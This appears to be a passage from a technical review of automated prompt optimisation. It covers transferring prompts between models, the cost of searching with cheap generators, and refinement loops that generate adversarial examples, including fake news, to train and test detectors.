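PromptBridge came close to the native prompts on o3 and beat them on o4-mini. Summarising the pairs of prompts seems to matter, because GPT-5's general optimiser, which didn't have the summary, gained less. Showing GPT-5 the pairs without a summary worked almost as well on o4-mini but badly on Llama, where the average fell below the old prompt's.

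The gains over the old prompt are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that the old prompt can also be seen as a default prompt, so part of the gain may come from refining a prompt for the first time. PromptBridge's best-known results are its relative gains over direct transfer to o3, which were 27% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, and 39% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a command line. With GPT-4o as the new model, the relative gain on SWE-Bench was only 2.5%.

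The results were weaker still in a system with four cooperating agents. When all four agents moved to Llama, PromptBridge raised accuracy from 87.6% to 87.8%. When only the planning agent moved, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. A mapping between two models may therefore work poorly when other models also have to use the output.

Building the mapping also requires searches on both models, which is a lot of work for a single prompt. The method makes more sense for a team with dozens of similar prompts.

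### Searching cheap and deploying strong

In most refinement loops, the generator is the model that will eventually use the prompt. In the IBM Research study *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested whether it has to be. They ran GEPA with the cheapest available generator and a strong rewriter, then moved the finished prompt unchanged to a more expensive model. For comparison, they ran GEPA with the expensive model in both roles.

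The study covers eleven models and four tasks from the original GEPA experiments: HotpotQA, IFBench, LiveBench-Math and HoVer. The cheap generators were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3-8B, which the team hosted itself. The rewriters were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each search ran three times with the same rollout budget for each task.

The cheap search matched or beat the expensive model's own search in 36 of 48 deployments. With the two commercial generators, it cost between 5.6 and 54 times less. The largest savings were on Gemini models that write long chains of reasoning for every answer. Here are six of the deployments, chosen to include losses as well as wins:

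| Task and new model | Seed prompt | Prompt from cheap search | Native prompt | Cost of cheap search | Cost of native search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.6 | 59.4 | 50.4 | $7.30 | $102.00 |
| IFBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 54.6 | 47.1 | $2.40 | $16.40 |
| HoVer, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 64.2 | 59.0 | $11.40 | $491.00 |
| LiveBench-Math, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.1 | 75.2 | 76.4 | $2.90 | $16.30 |
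| HoVer, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 | $10.20 | $81.30 |
| IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 | $7.40 | $274.80 |

Across all 48 deployments, the prompt from the cheap search scored on average 2.8% higher than the native prompt in relative terms. The worst result was 6.1% lower (HoVer on Haiku) and the best was 17.9% higher. When Oved and colleagues gave less weight to the noisier results, the average difference fell slightly below zero. The deployments also aren't fully independent, because several cheap searches are compared with the same native prompt. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of search give about equally good prompts than that the cheap one gives better ones.

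### Why the rewriter matters

The cheap search has a weaker generator but usually a stronger rewriter. To separate the effects of these two differences, Oved and colleagues ran all four combinations of generator and rewriter on IFBench and tested the resulting prompts on Haiku.

| Generator during the search | Rewriter | Score on Haiku | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | $1.95 |
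| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | $22.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.0 | $28.52 |

(These costs are higher than in the previous table because they correct for missing log entries.)

With nano as the generator, using Sonnet as the stronger rewriter added 15.1 points for $1.16. Switching the generator back to Haiku added only 1.4 points for another $25, a small difference for three runs. The cheap search therefore beat Haiku's own search because it had a better rewriter. When both searches used Sonnet, the prompt optimised on Haiku was slightly better.

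The two prompts from the nano searches scored about the same on nano, 41.2 with Haiku as rewriter and 40.2 with Sonnet, but their scores on Haiku differed by 15 points. A team that looked only at scores from nano, the cheap model, would have had no reason to prefer the prompt that did better on Haiku.

The full results also suggest that transfer depends on the rewriter. In the published averages, prompts written by Sonnet matched or beat the native prompt in 19 of 20 deployments, compared with 11 of 20 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, where Sonnet and GPT-5.5 were tested on the same tasks and target models, Sonnet's prompts did so in all 12 deployments and GPT-5.5's in 8. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, so the counts don't establish a ranking of rewriters.

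The approach doesn't work if the cheap model scores near zero whatever the prompt, because the scores then don't separate good candidates from bad ones. The new model may also have no room to improve. On IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with the unrefined prompt than with the prompt from either search, and on LiveBench-Math the unrefined prompt scored within a few points of the refined ones for most models.

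Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment on two tasks with MIPROv2 instead of GEPA. The cheap searches again did at least as well as the expensive ones, so the result doesn't depend on GEPA's way of rewriting prompts.

### Working out the price

Oved and colleagues estimate the cost of a search as

cost = (K × N + 2 × A × b) × c(generator) + A × c(rewriter)

where A is the number of rewrites, b is the number of training examples in the quick comparison, and K is the number of rewrites that pass it. N is the number of validation examples, and c is the price of one call. The factor of 2 is there because the old and new prompts both have to run on the b examples.

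A search with A = 40, K = 10, N = 300 and b = 3 needs 40 rewriter calls and 3,240 generator calls. Validation takes 3,000 of the generator calls (10 × 300), and the quick comparisons take the other 240 (2 × 40 × 3).

Suppose each generator call uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and each rewriter call uses 8,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. These token counts are invented, but the prices are from the study. The rewriter is Claude Sonnet 5, which costs $1.52 per million input tokens and $7.60 per million output tokens.

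| Generator | Price per million tokens (input, output) | 3,240 generator calls | 40 rewriter calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10, $0.40 | $1.30 | $0.94 | $2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.76, $3.80 | $11.08 | $0.94 | $12.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00, $6.00 | $16.20 | $0.94 | $17.14 |

If Luna reasoned at length and wrote 2,000 tokens per answer, its search would cost about $46, or 21 times as much as the search on nano. Using Haiku instead of Sonnet as the rewriter would save 47 cents, which isn't worth it if the score drops by anything close to the 15 points lost on IFBench.

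However, the saving on Haiku is less than $10. A team with one prompt would probably spend more than that deciding which method to use, so it may as well search on the new model directly. The cheap search is more useful when a team has many prompts, or when the new model writes long answers and a full search costs hundreds of dollars.

A cheap search can also cost more later, because it often produces a longer prompt. For HotpotQA on Haiku, the prompt from the cheap search added about 840 input tokens per question, which used up the $35 saved on the search after roughly 50,000 questions. On IFBench, the saving was used up after 24,000 questions. On HoVer, the saving was never used up, because the prompt from the cheap search was also cheaper to run. Some providers charge less for text that repeats in every request, and this discount would raise the number of questions needed to use up the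 HotpotQA saving to about 277,000.

### Searching again on the new model

A full search on the new model takes the most compute, but it is the only option that corrects that model's own errors during the search. It also worked best in the four-way comparison on IFBench, provided it had a strong rewriter.

The search can start from the old prompt or from scratch. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) recommends starting from the old prompt and keeping the parts that work. It warns that a loop that reacts only to errors can quickly overwrite important instructions, because when a rule prevents errors, the critic has none to report. The method also gives the rewriter feedback about what the prompt does well. Starting from the old prompt is risky if it contains rules that corrected the old model's tendencies, so it is worth first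 comparing the old prompt with the seed prompt on the new model.

### What makes a prompt portable

Oved and colleagues suggest that prompts optimised on a weak generator transfer well because their instructions are more explicit. A weak generator fails when an instruction is ambiguous, so the rewriter has to add rules, which a stronger model can also follow. A strong generator resolves the ambiguity itself, so a prompt optimised on it may remain ambiguous.

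The prompts are consistent with this. Oved and colleagues compared 52 pairs, each with one prompt from a cheap search and one native prompt for the same task and model. The cheap-search prompt was longer in 40 pairs, with a median ratio of 1.29. For their length, the cheap-search prompts also contained more directives such as "must" and "always" (a median of 1.26 times as many), more prohibitions (1.17 times) and more words in capitals (2.8 times). In one IFBench pair, both prompts included a rule to repeat a request word for word when asked. The rule was in six parts in the cheap-search prompt and a single paragraph in the native prompt.

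This is only a correlation, because nobody made the same prompt more or less explicit and measured the effect. The stronger rewriter may also just write more detailed prompts. Explicit rules can also do harm, as they did when Qwen3-8B used Gemini's grammar-correction prompt.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) removed as much text as possible from a prompt for turning requests for Python programs into logical expressions. Starting from a worked example of 1,749 characters, they deleted pieces and kept each deletion if the model's output stayed the same on two test inputs. The method comes from software testing, where programmers use it to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. Across six open models, each at two temperature settings, the method removed an average of 65.3% of the characters.

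Each model then received the examples shortened for the other five. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 pairs of model and examples produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairs did, with an average of 75.1%. If unusable pairs count as zero, the averages are about 57% and 70%.

| Model used for shortening | Temperature | Length in tokens | Result on the other five models |
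|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 29 | less than 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 63 | no usable output |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 90 | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.5 | 97 | 93.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 153 | 88.8% |

The Qwen results are the most informative because the same model produced one version that worked on no other model and a longer one that worked on almost every model. If a model can infer missing text, the procedure can delete material that other models need. Length doesn't fully explain the results, since the longest example did slightly worse than two shorter ones. Alfageeh and colleagues tested a single narrow task with two inputs, so they can't show how far this applies to other prompts. Their results are still a good reason not to cut a prompt to the minimum that works on one model if it may be used with another.

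### Why some transfers work better than others

The IBM results look much better than most of those in the transfer matrices, where prompts often helped a new model but did worse than its native prompt, and sometimes did harm. One possible explanation is the direction of transfer, since Oved and colleagues moved prompts only to more expensive models. *PromptBridge* gives an example on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B scored 10.8 points lower with GPT-5's prompt than with its own, while GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points lower with Llama's. (The paper gives the same score for Llama with GPT-4o's prompt as with GPT-5's, so one of these figures may be a mistake.)

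Direction can't fully explain the results, though. Oved and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini refine prompts for itself, then moved them to the more expensive Haiku. On all four tasks, these prompts scored 1.0 to 7.3 points lower than Haiku's native prompts. They also scored lower than the prompts Sonnet had written for the much weaker nano. A strong rewriter seems to matter more than a small gap between the two models.

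A transfer within Google's Gemini family gave less encouraging results for moving prompts to a more capable model. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a task that involved finding mistakes in bracket sequences, the new prompts raised Flash's accuracy from 63% to 91%. The same method raised accuracy only from 72.5% to 80% for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 42.5% to 47.5% for Flash-lite.

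Pro thus started above Flash but ended below it. Sayana and colleagues conclude that the prompts could be improved further for Pro, but they didn't run a search on it, so the target regret is unknown. The test had fewer than 50 questions, so Pro's gain is about three questions and could be luck. The result would fit the idea that a weak rewriter produces less portable prompts, but this rewriter also had special training, which could have affected how well its prompts transferred.

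The IBM study's seed prompts were only 12 to 74 tokens long, which probably helped too. They left room for a good rewriter to add plenty of information that any model could use, whereas the grammar study's seed was already detailed.

A small generator is only useful if roughly the same prompts work best on it and on the new model. The evidence is divided. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *S2LPP*, found that question-answering prompts ranked consistently across small and large models, and used a small model to choose prompts for a larger one. But Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, cites earlier work in which prompt rankings from different models matched only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both findings can be true if clearly bad prompts are bad across models but the best of several good prompts varies. Searching with a small generator would then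 still work, as long as the rewriter supplies good candidates.

### A decision procedure

These steps begin with the cheapest option and move to a search only if there is a reason to.

1. While the old model is still available, record its answers to a few hundred examples. They are the standard that the new system has to meet.
2. Run the old prompt and a one-line seed prompt on the new model with the same examples. Count unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.
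3. If the format is the main problem, correct the output instructions, add examples of the right format, and repeat step 2.
4. If the old prompt meets the standard and clearly beats the seed prompt, use it for now. If the seed prompt does as well, use that instead, because the old rules no longer help.
5. If the result isn't good enough, or a few more points would be worth paying for, run a search with the strongest affordable rewriter. Start from whichever prompt did better in step 2. For a single prompt, use the new model as the generator unless this would cost hundreds of dollars.
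6. If a full search is too expensive, use a cheap generator that already gets a fair share of the examples right. Judge the finished prompts by their scores on the new model, not by their validation scores on the cheap one. In the IBM study, cheap searches ended with lower validation scores than expensive ones in 29 of 32 comparisons.
7. For dozens of similar prompts, refine a few on both models, learn a mapping from them, and translate the others. Test every translated prompt, since a mapping can help on average and still damage some of them.
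8. Compare the chosen prompt with the old one on examples that played no part in the earlier steps. Adopt it only if the gain is clear and worth any increase in running costs, and keep the old prompt in case of problems.
9. Repeat step 2 after every model update, as the coin-flip study advises for its own test, even if the provider describes the update as minor.

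## Generating adversarial data with a refinement loop

A refinement loop can also produce adversarial data, which are examples that a particular system is likely to get wrong. Researchers use them to test or train the system. The loop needs a writer model that produces the examples and a model under test that answers or classifies them.

*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (2024) describes an early version of this loop. In each round, a language model proposed new instructions for restyling fake news, based on how much the previous ones had confused a detector. The detector trained over the same rounds. Adversarial in-context learning also sets two models against each other, but it is used to improve a prompt, and the examples are a by-product.

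### What the critic has to reward

A useful adversarial example fools the model under test, has a correct label, and differs from the other examples. A critic could therefore score a batch of n examples as

value = h₁ × v₁ × d₁ + … + hₙ × vₙ × dₙ

where h is 1 if the model gets the example wrong, v is 1 if the label is correct, and d is 1 if the example is not a near copy of an earlier one. Each is 0 otherwise. The three have to be multiplied, because in a sum a very hard example could earn a good score despite a wrong label.

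Wrong labels are the greatest danger because they make easy examples look hard. Suppose there are two classes, the writer mislabels a share w of its examples, and the model under test has a true accuracy of a on all of them. Among the examples the model seems to get wrong, the mislabelled share is

w × a / ( w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a) )

If the writer mislabels 5% of its examples and the model is 90% accurate, 32% of the apparent errors are mislabelled examples that the model got right. If the model is 98% accurate, the share is 72%, so the problem gets worse as the model under test improves. Rewarding the writer for apparent errors may also train it to produce more ambiguous examples, which would raise its mislabelling rate, w, from round to round.

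Checking the labels is manageable because people need to check only the examples that seem to fool the model. If 5% of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and the model is 90% accurate, there are 140 such examples.

Some evidence suggests that variety matters too. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) made training data for detectors of four faults in AI answers, including toxicity and invented facts. They used activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it writes. For each fault, they tried 28 settings and trained a detector on the output of each. The settings whose outputs showed the fault most strongly tended to produce worse detectors, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.79. The harmonic mean of success, coherence and variety, which is low if any one of them is low, correlated positively with detector quality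 for all four faults, though only at 0.27 to 0.43 with the best of three measures of variety.

*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that refining the writer's prompt consistently made the data more varied, but whether the data became more useful depended on the task.

### Rising difficulty in SIPDO

*SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial examples to repair a prompt. One agent writes harder and harder questions, and another revises the prompt when it fails on them.

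1. Pick an answer at random, in proportion to how often it occurs in real data.
2. Have the writer produce a question with that answer at the current level of difficulty.
3. Run the generator on the question with the current prompt. If it answers correctly, go to the next level.
4. If it fails, ask a model to explain the error and suggest a change, then edit the prompt.
5. Test the new prompt on the failed questions, then on every synthetic question so far. If any fail, go back to step 4.

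Most tasks had ten levels of difficulty, and two had 20. The check against all earlier questions is sensible because a new rule can easily break something that used to work.

In the paper's notation, the writer tries to maximise

E[ L( f(x; p), y ) ] − (1/λ) × KL( q(y) ‖ p*(y) )

where L is the generator's loss on a synthetic question x with answer y, which is high when it answers wrongly. KL measures how far the answers' frequencies q(y) depart from their real frequencies p*(y), and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper gives the loss the opposite sign in one place, which would reward easy questions.) The penalty stops the writer from relying on rare answers, but nothing in the formula checks that an answer is right. The paper's theoretical guarantee simply assumes that it is.

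For questions about geometric shapes, Yu and colleagues used a program that counted the lines and arcs in each drawing and rejected it if they didn't match the intended shape. They switched off a more general check to save time, but recommend it for messier data. One of their synthetic questions shows why it might be needed. In it, Bob breaks a bakery's rule about entering one at a time, the shop becomes overcrowded, and a shelf of pastries falls over. The recorded answer is that Bob caused this, but reasonable people could disagree.

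The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of reasoning tests.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | APE | PromptAgent | SIPDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 82.4 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.2 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.5 | 69.3 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

On three sets of logic problems, SIPDO averaged 86.4% accuracy with GPT-4o, compared with 82.0% for a method that combines the model with a symbolic logic solver. GPT-4o is now an old model. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the synthetic questions, because after each round the loop also tested its prompts on real questions and, if accuracy was too low, revised the prompts using the questions answered incorrectly.

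Removing the rising difficulty lowered the BIG-Bench average from 89.1% to 73.7% on GPT-4o and from 87.3% to 66.1% on GPT-4o-mini. These drops are weaker support for the idea than their size suggests, because the loop without rising difficulty is a weak baseline. It apparently wrote poor prompts, since 73.7% is well below the 81.5% of the plain step-by-step prompt. Yu and colleagues also tried asking for the most unusual questions from the start. This brought no measurable gain, because the generator solved the questions at once or they were only slight variations on existing ones.

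### Aiming at recorded failures

The Forge system, from *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, bases new examples on the generator's actual mistakes. It groups failures by cause and writes four kinds of example for each cause. In one case, the generator answered "Michael J. Fox" when the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". The four new questions were:

- one about another actor that also requires the full name
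- one about another actor that requires the professional name
- one about Fox again, but asking for the professional name
- one that requires a musician's full name, with articles about other people of the same name as distractions

The second and third are meant to stop the rewriter from adding an overly broad rule, such as always giving the full name. A loop that collected only failures of the original kind would encourage that rule.

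A separate model with search tools checks every new example. On four tasks, it admitted 234 of 270 examples. Eighteen of the rejected examples were invalid, mostly because of wrong answers or incomplete evidence. The checker is a language model, so the admission rate does not measure how many labels are right.

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the generator, adding synthetic data helped only when it targeted a known weakness. Refining the prompt on the original data raised the average over eight tasks from 55.7 to 64.2. Adding synthetic examples based on randomly chosen training items lowered it to 62.4. Basing them on recorded failures instead raised it to 68.2, and using the four kinds of example raised it to 72.2.

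### A writer and a detector in SALF

Tian, Ho and Chen (2025), in *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, present SALF, which sets a fake-news writer against a detector and refines both through their prompts. The detector is a debate between two teams of models, one arguing that a story is true and the other that it is fake, with another model as judge. After each debate, a critic describes the flaws the debate exposed, and a rewriter revises the writer's prompt. If the judge accepted the fake story, SALF also gives the team arguing that it is fake a warning about the writer's strategy.

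The writer's score is

0.5 × evasion + 0.5 × similarity

where evasion is the share of stories that the judge accepts, and similarity measures how well a story keeps the original's meaning. The second term protects the label, since a story that makes the same false claim is still fake. But because the terms are added, a story that always fools the judge and has nothing to do with the original scores as well as a perfectly faithful one that never does.

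Human evaluators judged that 98% of the refined stories in their sample kept the original meaning. Similar meaning doesn't guarantee a correct label, though, because a milder version of a false claim can be partly true. In one of the failures, the writer added an argument in an organic grocery store and a basket of avocados to a celebrity story, and these invented details made it easier to recognise as fake.

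Tian and colleagues tested the refined stories on five detectors, using Chinese social media posts (Weibo21) and English celebrity news (GossipCop). The table gives each detector's F1 score for fake stories.

| Detector | Weibo21 before | Weibo21 after | GossipCop before | GossipCop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.186 | 0.452 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.723 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.119 |
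| ENDEF | 0.711 | 0.495 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| ARG | 0.764 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.565 |
| ARG-D | 0.745 | 0.360 | 0.619 | 0.501 |

The average relative drop was 53.4% on Weibo21 and 34.2% on GossipCop. The first two detectors are general language models that also served in the loop, as debater and writer. The other three are trained detectors from outside the loop, and their average drop was only about 37% on Weibo21 and 12% on GossipCop.

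The detector improved much less. After one refinement, the share of refined fakes it caught rose from 16.5% to 21.7% on Weibo21 and from 44.9% to 53.4% on GossipCop. Tian and colleagues tested it only on fake stories, so they didn't measure false alarms, and a detector that called every story fake would have scored 100%. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the loop can improve a detector, though it is good evidence that the loop can generate hard examples.

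### A trained detector in RADAR

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the debate with DeBERTa-v3-base, a small classifier that is retrained in every round. The writer, one of three language models with about four billion parameters, changes some of the facts in real news articles.

Each of RADAR's five rounds produces 500 fakes from the same 500 real articles. The classifier then trains on these fakes and 500 newly sampled real articles. The writer receives an example of an earlier success, along with written feedback that includes the words that most influenced the classifier's decision and an explanation of what probably gave the fake away. RADAR isn't purely a prompt-refinement loop, because it also retrains the writer slightly after each round.

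The test set came from *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), which found that detectors that couldn't look up the news were easy to fool. RADAR therefore gives its classifier three related articles from a collection of about 811,000. The writer also gets related articles, as examples of news style.

Ma and colleagues compared RADAR with two baselines that used the same classifier and the same number of fakes, but a writer that did not change. In all cases the classifier could use related articles. The scores are ROC-AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a detector that ranks every fake as more suspicious than every real article.

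| Training method | Writer: Qwen3-4B | Writer: Gemma 3 4B | Writer: Phi-3.5-mini | Average on fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fakes at once, unchanging writer | 67.6 | 71.3 | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| Five rounds, unchanging writer | 71.4 | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.5 |
| RADAR | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

The last column is the most useful because no method used GPT-5.3 Instant in training. RADAR led the five-round baseline by about 5 points on these fakes, the same as on the main test set. What the classifier learned therefore also worked against a different and much stronger model.

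Looking up related articles mattered more than the contest between the writer and the classifier. Averaged over the three writers, RADAR scored 75.0 when both the writer and the classifier had related articles, 69.8 when only the classifier did, 63.3 when only the writer did, and 59.7 when neither did. The five-round baseline averaged 69.9, so RADAR lost its advantage when its writer had no related articles.

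Feedback also helped. The average fell from 75.0 to 72.5 without the written feedback, to 71.7 without the examples of earlier successes, and to 70.1 without both. The last figure is again about the same as the baseline, which suggests that the writer needs both good source material and information about its failures.

All these results come from one set of news articles and, apparently, single training runs. Nobody checked the fakes by hand. RADAR labels everything the writer produces as fake, so an article in which the writer changed no facts would train the classifier to label true news as fake. The improvement on the test sets suggests this didn't happen often.

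Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that a method for generating varied adversarial inputs has been used to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Prompts tuned by hand

Deshpande and colleagues used hand-tuned prompts as their baseline. For each fault, they wrote a prompt, generated a small sample, and checked whether the answers showed the fault and made sense. They then added definitions and format rules, and repeated the process for four to six rounds.

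They replaced the faulty answers in real training data with the resulting answers, trained a Mistral-7B detector on this data, and tested it on real examples. The scores are again ROC-AUC.

| Fault | Original faulty answers | Hand-tuned prompt | Best steering setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) | 94.4 | 73.9 | 78.1 |
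| Claims the source doesn't support | 76.8 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| Toxicity | 92.6 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

The best steering setting beat the hand-tuned prompt for three of the four faults. But its score is the highest of 28 on the test, so part of its lead is probably luck. Only 29 of the 112 settings beat the hand-tuned prompt.

More strikingly, the hand-tuned prompts fell far short of the original data, by more than 20 points for sycophancy, possibly because the researchers judged their drafts on how clearly they showed the fault and how well they read, but not on variety. The sycophancy prompt also limited answers to two sentences, so the detector may have learned to recognise short answers instead of sycophantic ones. A loop that trained a small detector on each batch and scored it on real examples might have caught both problems, though each round would have taken much more computation.

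The study has no automatically refined prompt, so it can't show whether a loop would have done better. SIPDO, SALF, RADAR and Forge compare their loops with other automatic methods, fixed writers or existing data, but not with adversarial examples generated from an expert's prompt. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on whether automatic refinement beats an expert at writing prompts for adversarial examples. Comparisons on ordinary tasks are a poor substitute because they don't involve the risk of rewarding wrong labels.

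### Counting only the valid examples

Rewarding examples with wrong labels can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a loop produces 400 examples that fool a detector, and an expert's prompt produces 300. If a manual check finds that 30% of the loop's examples are mislabelled but only 5% of the expert's, the loop has 280 correctly labelled examples and the expert's prompt has 285.

| | Loop | Expert's prompt |
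|---|---|---|
| Examples that seem to fool the detector | 400 | 300 |
| Mislabelled | 120 | 15 |
| Valid | 280 | 285 |
| Checking time at two minutes each | 13 h 20 min | 10 h |
| Checking time per valid example | 2.9 min | 2.1 min |
| Score of a perfect detector on the unchecked set | 70% | 95% |

The expert is now slightly ahead and needs less checking. If a quarter of the loop's valid examples and a tenth of the expert's are near copies, the totals fall to 210 for the loop and about 256 for the expert.

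The last row matters if a team tests a detector on the examples without checking them. A perfect detector would score only 70% on the loop's set, and a team that tried to raise that score would be training the detector to make mistakes. A team that used the unchecked set as training data would be training on 120 wrong labels instead of 15.

Checking a sample can reveal a problem this large, but it can't settle which method is better. If people check 100 examples from each set and find 30 wrong labels in the loop's and 5 in the expert's, the 95% Wilson intervals imply 242 to 312 valid examples for the loop and 266 to 294 for the expert. The expert's range lies entirely within the loop's, so a comparison this close requires checking every example. The checkers also shouldn't see the intended label, since people tend to agree with a label they can already see.

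Even a full count doesn't show which set is more useful. A better comparison would be to train the same detector separately on equal numbers of valid examples from each source, then test both versions on real cases from neither source. The test cases should include many ordinary ones, to measure false alarms.

### Moving the prompt or moving the examples

After a refinement loop succeeds, a team can reuse the refined prompt with a different writer model or the finished examples on a different detector.

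Hardly any evidence shows how well a refined prompt works when moved to a different writer model. SALF used DeepSeek V3 as its writer throughout, and RADAR ran a separate loop for each of its three writers. The transfer matrices for ordinary tasks suggest that results would vary a good deal. A new writer may also make more labelling errors under the same prompt, and these would look like an improvement if the team counted only the examples that fooled the detector.

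The evidence for transferring finished examples between models is better. SALF's stories lowered the scores of the three trained detectors outside the loop, although the effect on ENDEF was small for celebrity news. However, fooling several detectors doesn't prove that an example is valid. If an example is mislabelled, every good detector will appear to get it wrong, so mislabelled examples transfer better than any others. The examples that fool all the detectors therefore most need a human check.

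Forge's examples also helped other methods that trained on them. The table gives test scores with the original training data and with Forge's examples added, for three prompt optimisers and for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. (ACE is an optimiser that builds up a structured list of advice.)

| Task | MIPROv2 | ACE | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68 → 73 | 70 → 73 | 66 → 75 | 57 → 65 |
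| FiNER-139 (labelling financial figures) | 67 → 70 | 69 → 71 | 68 → 74 | 69 → 73 |
| LawBench (legal judgments) | 38 → 47 | 54 → 57 | 50 → 55 | 43 → 51 |

The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests small test sets, so a single gain of two or three points is weak evidence. The rise in all 12 scores with the same optimisation budget is more convincing. The experiment shows that the examples work with other training methods, but it doesn't show that they expose other models' weaknesses, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the only model tested.

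For now, the finished examples are safer to keep than the prompt. People can check each label once, and it stays correct whichever detector uses it, unless the facts change. Running the prompt on a new writer model produces new examples, and someone has to check their labels too.
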